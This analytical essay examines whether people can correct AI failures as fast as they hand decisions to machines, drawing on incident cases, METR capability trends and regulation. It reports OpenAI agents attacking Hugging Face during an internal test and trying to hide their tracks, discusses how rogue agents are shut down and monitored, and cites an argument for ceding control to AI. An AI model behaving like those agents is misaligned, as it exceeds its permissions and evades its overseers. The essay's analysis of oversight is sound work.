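AI leaders were already arguing in public over whether people should hand over such decisions at all when Axios published its November report about Anthropic. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios reported that some employees close to Dario Amodei had come to agree that humans will and should hand over authority safely rather than fight to keep it. Anthropic disputed this, saying that Amodei had consistently supported human oversight and that it trains Claude to preserve human control.

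Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that curing cancer in exchange for losing "all agency and control and voice in the future" was "a terrible sales pitch".

Amodei objected to government by AI on grounds of legitimacy. In a post reproduced by NDTV Profit, he compared it to autocracy, whose supporters have long promised faster and better decisions. Even if they were right, he wrote, people should not give up self-determination for efficiency. He thought AI could instead help citizens find common ground and settle conflicts. He also criticised unnamed chief executives who say AI should be "just a tool" but don't build their products any differently.

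The Straits Times reported this alongside two of his earlier remarks. In a February interview with The New York Times, he said that where lives or safety are at stake, people would "really want to turn it over" to AI. In late 2024, he predicted that AI systems would be leaders and give orders to humans. Neither remark contradicts his objection to government by AI, since the first is about particular kinds of decision and the second is a forecast, but they do suggest that he expects machines to make many decisions.

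All three men lead work at companies that sell AI, and Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic's competitors privately worried that talk of ceding control would increase political resistance. The men's statements are therefore better evidence of what they think the public will accept than of what their companies will build.

Davidson argues, as none of them did, that it could be "a grave mistake" not to hand control to aligned AI, because humans are selfish and often incompetent. Amodei's objection would hold even if Davidson were right about humans. By Chin and colleagues' definition, people could delegate much of government and stay in control if they could still set and change the goals. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people would lose this ability while elections and job titles stayed the same, which could happen even if everyone in the dispute opposed it.

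### Evidence to look for

The argument makes predictions that people can check as AI takes over more work:

| What to watch | Evidence for the argument | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Countries where wages shrink fastest as a share of income | Policy follows public opinion less than it used to | Policy follows public opinion as closely as before |
| People whose work nobody needs any more | They lose benefits and legal protection | They keep them, or gain new ones |
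| Companies that keep people in charge | They lose to rivals that don't, even after governments try to protect them | They survive, or common rules remove their disadvantage |
| People with capable AI advisers | They adopt the adviser's aims, or understand their situation but can't change it | They get more of what they wanted beforehand, such as successful appeals |
| Handovers that most people come to oppose | They stay in place because reversing them costs too much | Governments or companies reverse them |

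More use of AI wouldn't support either side, because people can delegate a task and still control the result. Falling wages alone would be weak evidence, since taxes and payments could make up for them. It would be useful to compare places that started with similar institutions but where people have since become less necessary to the economy by different amounts.

It would also matter who gained the influence that most people lost. If a few owners could still change what the machines did, that would fit Davidson's prediction of concentrated power better. If even the owners tried to change what the machines did and couldn't, that would be much stronger evidence for Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

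## Whether correction can keep pace with the handover

The argument for gradual disempowerment assumes that people won't stop the process in time. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people will have decades to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society only as fast as people could reorganise their work around them.

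### Why failures might stay manageable

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of AI methods from the products people build with them and from the everyday use of those products. A new method can spread around the world overnight, but habits, workplaces and laws change slowly. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. The gains came once factory owners rebuilt their plants around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

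Adoption tends to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. The two researchers had helped compile a list of about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, partly because complex models are hard to test. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis.

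They also expect organisations to limit what they delegate. Letting a system do a large job from start to finish saves money but makes its errors harder to catch, and they call this trade-off a "natural check against ceding too much control". They prefer audits, monitoring, automatic shutdowns and narrow permissions to having a person approve every action, because they expect that person to start approving actions without checking them or the firm to lose to a less careful rival.

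Accidents give companies a reason to improve. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking firms once competed at the expense of safety, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such races end when regulation makes firms bear the cost of poor safety. Among driverless car developers, Uber sold its unit and Cruise lost its licence, while the more cautious Waymo took the lead. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety was partly responsible for these results, though a handful of companies is weak evidence for a general rule. They allow for exceptions, such as a company so large that its failure would do widespread damage, or harm that is hard to trace to a product, as with social media. They do not cover military AI.

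The Hugging Face attack led them to revise part of this. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in September 2026, they admit to having been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and to having paid too little attention to accidents during development and testing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so slow adoption by customers offered no protection. But they point out that the misbehaviour became public while the agents were still bad at hiding their tracks and far from causing serious harm. If that pattern holds, people will get warnings before a disaster.

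*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that a gradual start doesn't show that AI will follow the same course as earlier technologies. This is correct, because a slow process and an accelerating one can look alike at first. So it is worth checking how quickly people have corrected failures so far.

### How long correction has taken

The times in the table run from the start of the harmful behaviour unless the entry gives another starting point.

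| Case | Until someone noticed | Until it stopped | Who could stop it | Who bore most of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Futures crash, 2010 | Minutes | About 13 minutes | The exchange, automatically | Investors who sold near the bottom |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Minutes after the market opened | About 45 minutes | Knight | Knight |
| Waymo in the blackout, 2025 | Under an hour | About 55 minutes after requests surged | Waymo | Emergency services and people stuck in traffic |
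| PocketOS, 2026 | Only afterwards | Nine seconds, when the deletion was complete | Nobody in time | PocketOS and its customers |
| Hugging Face attack, 2026 | First signs about six weeks before the attack | About a week | OpenAI | Hugging Face and OpenAI |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | A test pilot saw the danger in 2012 | More than four months after the first crash | Boeing, airlines and regulators | Passengers and crews |
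| Waymo in closed freeway lanes, 2026 | Within two months | About seven months, after a failed repair | Waymo and California's DMV | Other road users, who bore the risk |
| Robodebt, 2015–19 | Lawyers warned before it began | More than four years | Ministers | Benefit recipients |
| Petrol pricing in Germany, from about 2017 | About three years, by researchers | No sign that it has stopped | Unclear | Drivers |

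In four of these cases (Knight, Hugging Face, the 737 MAX and Robodebt), somebody had information about the problem before the main harm began. Better detection alone would not have helped much, because people failed to read, understand or act on the warnings.

Quick correction seems to require visible harm, to begin with, which a market crash causes and a slightly inflated petrol price doesn't.

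The AI scientist Joshua Joseph explains in Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says* that shutting down a rogue agent requires tracing the harmful act to it, finding its hardware and the person responsible, and having a way to force a shutdown. OpenAI could do all of this in July because the agents ran in its own tests. It would be much harder if an agent ran in a country that refused to help, or on computers spread across several countries.

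The person who can stop the machine needs a reason to do so. Knight had one because it was losing its own money, but the government had less reason to stop Robodebt because other people were paying for it.

Finally, correction requires something to fall back on. Traders can wait out a five-second pause, and airlines had other aircraft to fly when regulators grounded the 737 MAX. PocketOS had only a three-month-old copy of its data, and the Finnish accountants had forgotten how to do their calculations by hand. A fallback can decay while the machine works well, so a handover that was easy to reverse at first may become very hard to reverse over the years.

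These nine cases are not a random sample, because the table can't include harm that nobody has noticed or the many small faults that staff fix before anyone writes about them. The cases show what can delay correction, but not how long the delay typically is.

### Why harm can grow while machines improve

The total harm from delegated decisions in a year is roughly:

*decisions delegated × failure rate × loss per failure*

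Suppose a firm delegates a million decisions a year, one in 1,000 goes wrong, and each failure costs $100. The firm loses $100,000 a year. If it then delegates four times as many decisions and the failure rate halves, the loss doubles to $200,000. Similarly, Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles rose in 2025 as its fleet grew, even though its crash rate per mile fell.

A fault does more damage the longer it goes uncorrected, because the machine keeps repeating it. The total damage is roughly the number of bad decisions per hour, times the hours until somebody stops the machine, times the damage from each decision. Knight Capital's server made about 1,500 trades a second, so every minute of delay added about 90,000 trades. If a machine works ten times as fast as the one it replaces, people have to stop it in a tenth of the time to keep the damage the same.

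As in the rental-screening example, total harm can grow without leaving people worse off. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, suggests judging AI by the benefit that remains after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. He warns that damaging incidents may become a persistent part of life with AI agents. If they do, whether the technology is worth having would depend partly on the ability to limit and absorb the damage.

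The formula is also misleading when failures are rare and correlated. Suppose ordinary failures cost the firm's industry a total of $200,000 a year. Suppose also that every firm in the industry uses the same model, and that once in 50 years, on average, a shared fault costs them a total of $50 million. That fault costs an average of $1 million a year, five times as much as the ordinary failures, but there is an 82% chance that it won't occur in a given decade. An analyst with ten years of records would therefore probably see small and perhaps falling losses, and conclude that the industry was safe.

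Wider adoption makes this worse. If twice as many firms adopt the model, the shared fault costs $100 million but happens no more often, so the record of past faults gives no extra warning. The loss may also more than double if firms depend on the same small group of people to take over, as Waymo's cars did in the blackout.

### How fast machines are improving

METR measures AI progress by *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on mainly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

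The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that a tenfold rise from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI systems than a tenfold rise from 30 minutes to five hours.

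AI agents have also improved quickly at paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often they complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The success rate rose more than 16-fold, but the failure rate fell by only about 40%, from 97.5% to 58.7%. A client who responded by giving agents twice as many projects would have received more failed ones than before.

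Agents with longer time horizons won't necessarily fail less often in use, because people may respond by giving them harder tasks. By definition, an agent fails half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon. Each failure may also be more serious, since the agent has done more work before anyone checks it.

Inside AI companies, agents do less well than such trends might suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark-based estimates of this task length are 33 to 41 times longer. Part of the gap arises because METR times programmers with general skills, while an expert who knows the project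 may be up to ten times faster.

AI models are improving more slowly at judgement than at work that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and that its staff found none of the tests useful. This matters for oversight because deciding what could go wrong with a system takes judgement.

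### How fast people are handing work over

Measures of adoption are much less precise. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this came to only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. That figure is more than two years old, so we can't use it to judge how much people delegate now. In Persuasion's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the economic effects to take decades. The UK finance survey is more recent and fits this expectation, since only 2% of firms had agents with broad autonomy.

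Adoption can be slow for a long time and then speed up. Developers spent about two decades getting driverless cars ready for the public. Waymo's cars then drove roughly 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and about 220 million in the next 18 months. The long development period supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that dangerous work takes a long time to automate, but the later growth shows that the number of delegated decisions can multiply quickly once a system is good enough.

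OpenAI's researchers are probably among the fastest adopters. The median researcher's daily use of coding agents cost $2,400 at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. The agents' failure rate on two-to-four-hour tasks had fallen from 77% to 54% since March. At those rates, giving agents 43% more tasks would have left the number of failures unchanged. The rise in spending doesn't show how many more tasks agents were given, and most failed tasks do no harm beyond wasting time and money. But TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

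### Incident counts without a number of uses

The failure rate is the hardest term to measure. Researchers have built databases of AI incidents, but calculating a rate also requires knowing how many times people used the systems. Suppose a database records 100 incidents in 1 million sessions one year and 300 incidents the next. The rate fell from one in 10,000 sessions to about one in 33,000 if use grew to 10 million sessions, but rose to about one in 6,700 if use grew only to 2 million.

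The Loss of Control Observatory's rising count has this problem. Incident counts are also unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the AI Incident Database draws on news reports, so it contains whatever journalists found interesting. More reporting can make a technology look worse even as it gets safer. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in 2026 and announced a system for disclosing others. These disclosures should make the record more complete, but they will also raise the count.

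AI companies could supply the denominator for a failure rate, since they know how many sessions they run. Outsiders can compare Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers because Waymo publishes its mileage. For agents, a company would need to report the number of actions as well as sessions, because an agent that takes 1,000 steps has more chances to do damage than one that takes ten. It would also have to review a random sample of sessions, or it would count only the failures that somebody noticed.

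### Whether rules can keep up

Regulators can move fast after a visible shock, and they introduced trading pauses for individual shares within weeks of the 2010 crash. But they are usually slower. The EU, for example, postponed by 16 months the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems such as those used in welfare. If METR's doubling time holds, time horizons will grow about 22-fold in that period.

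Even describing AI takes too long to keep pace with its development. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), who work on the International AI Safety Report, explained why they had to publish an update within the year. US state legislators introduced 700 AI bills in 2024 and passed dozens. But in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan complain that the federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures that most sides support, such as transparency and audits.

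A law that makes companies pay for the damage their agents cause doesn't need updating for each new model, whereas a requirement to use a particular safety test can go out of date when one appears. Kapoor and Narayanan favour such liability, but it works poorly where victims can't trace the harm or the company can't afford to pay for it.

Regulators also need to know what is happening inside AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether AI is speeding up its own development. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and estimated, with much uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that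 METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that METR's access, unlike a bank examiner's, depends on company policy. The public may therefore learn of any further acceleration only when a company chooses to disclose it.

### Using AI to find and fix faults

AI might also speed up correction. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the precedent of *fuzzers*, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. Fuzzers find far more flaws than people could, and attackers can download them free. Yet they became mainly a defensive tool, partly because a program's owners have better access to it than attackers do. AI could extend this work. Software can also already monitor other software, and Anthropic's automated check caught many more dangerous commands than its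 human testers did.

The precedent has limits, because slow adoption holds back defenders more than attackers, who don't have to retrain staff or win a manager's approval before they use a new tool. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that hospitals, schools and power grids are poorly defended, and that teenagers were able to bring down leading websites during an earlier shift in the balance between attackers and defenders. AI checkers may also have the shared blind spots that Catalini and colleagues warned about.

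AI also speeds up only some of the steps in a correction. Suppose an agency takes 50 days to correct a fault: 10 to notice it, 5 to find its cause, 30 to decide what to do and 5 to install the repair. If AI makes noticing and diagnosis ten times as fast, the total falls only to 36.5 days. If the agency instead decides in advance who may stop the system and under what conditions, as exchanges do with circuit breakers, it might cut the 30 days to one and the total to 21, even without AI.
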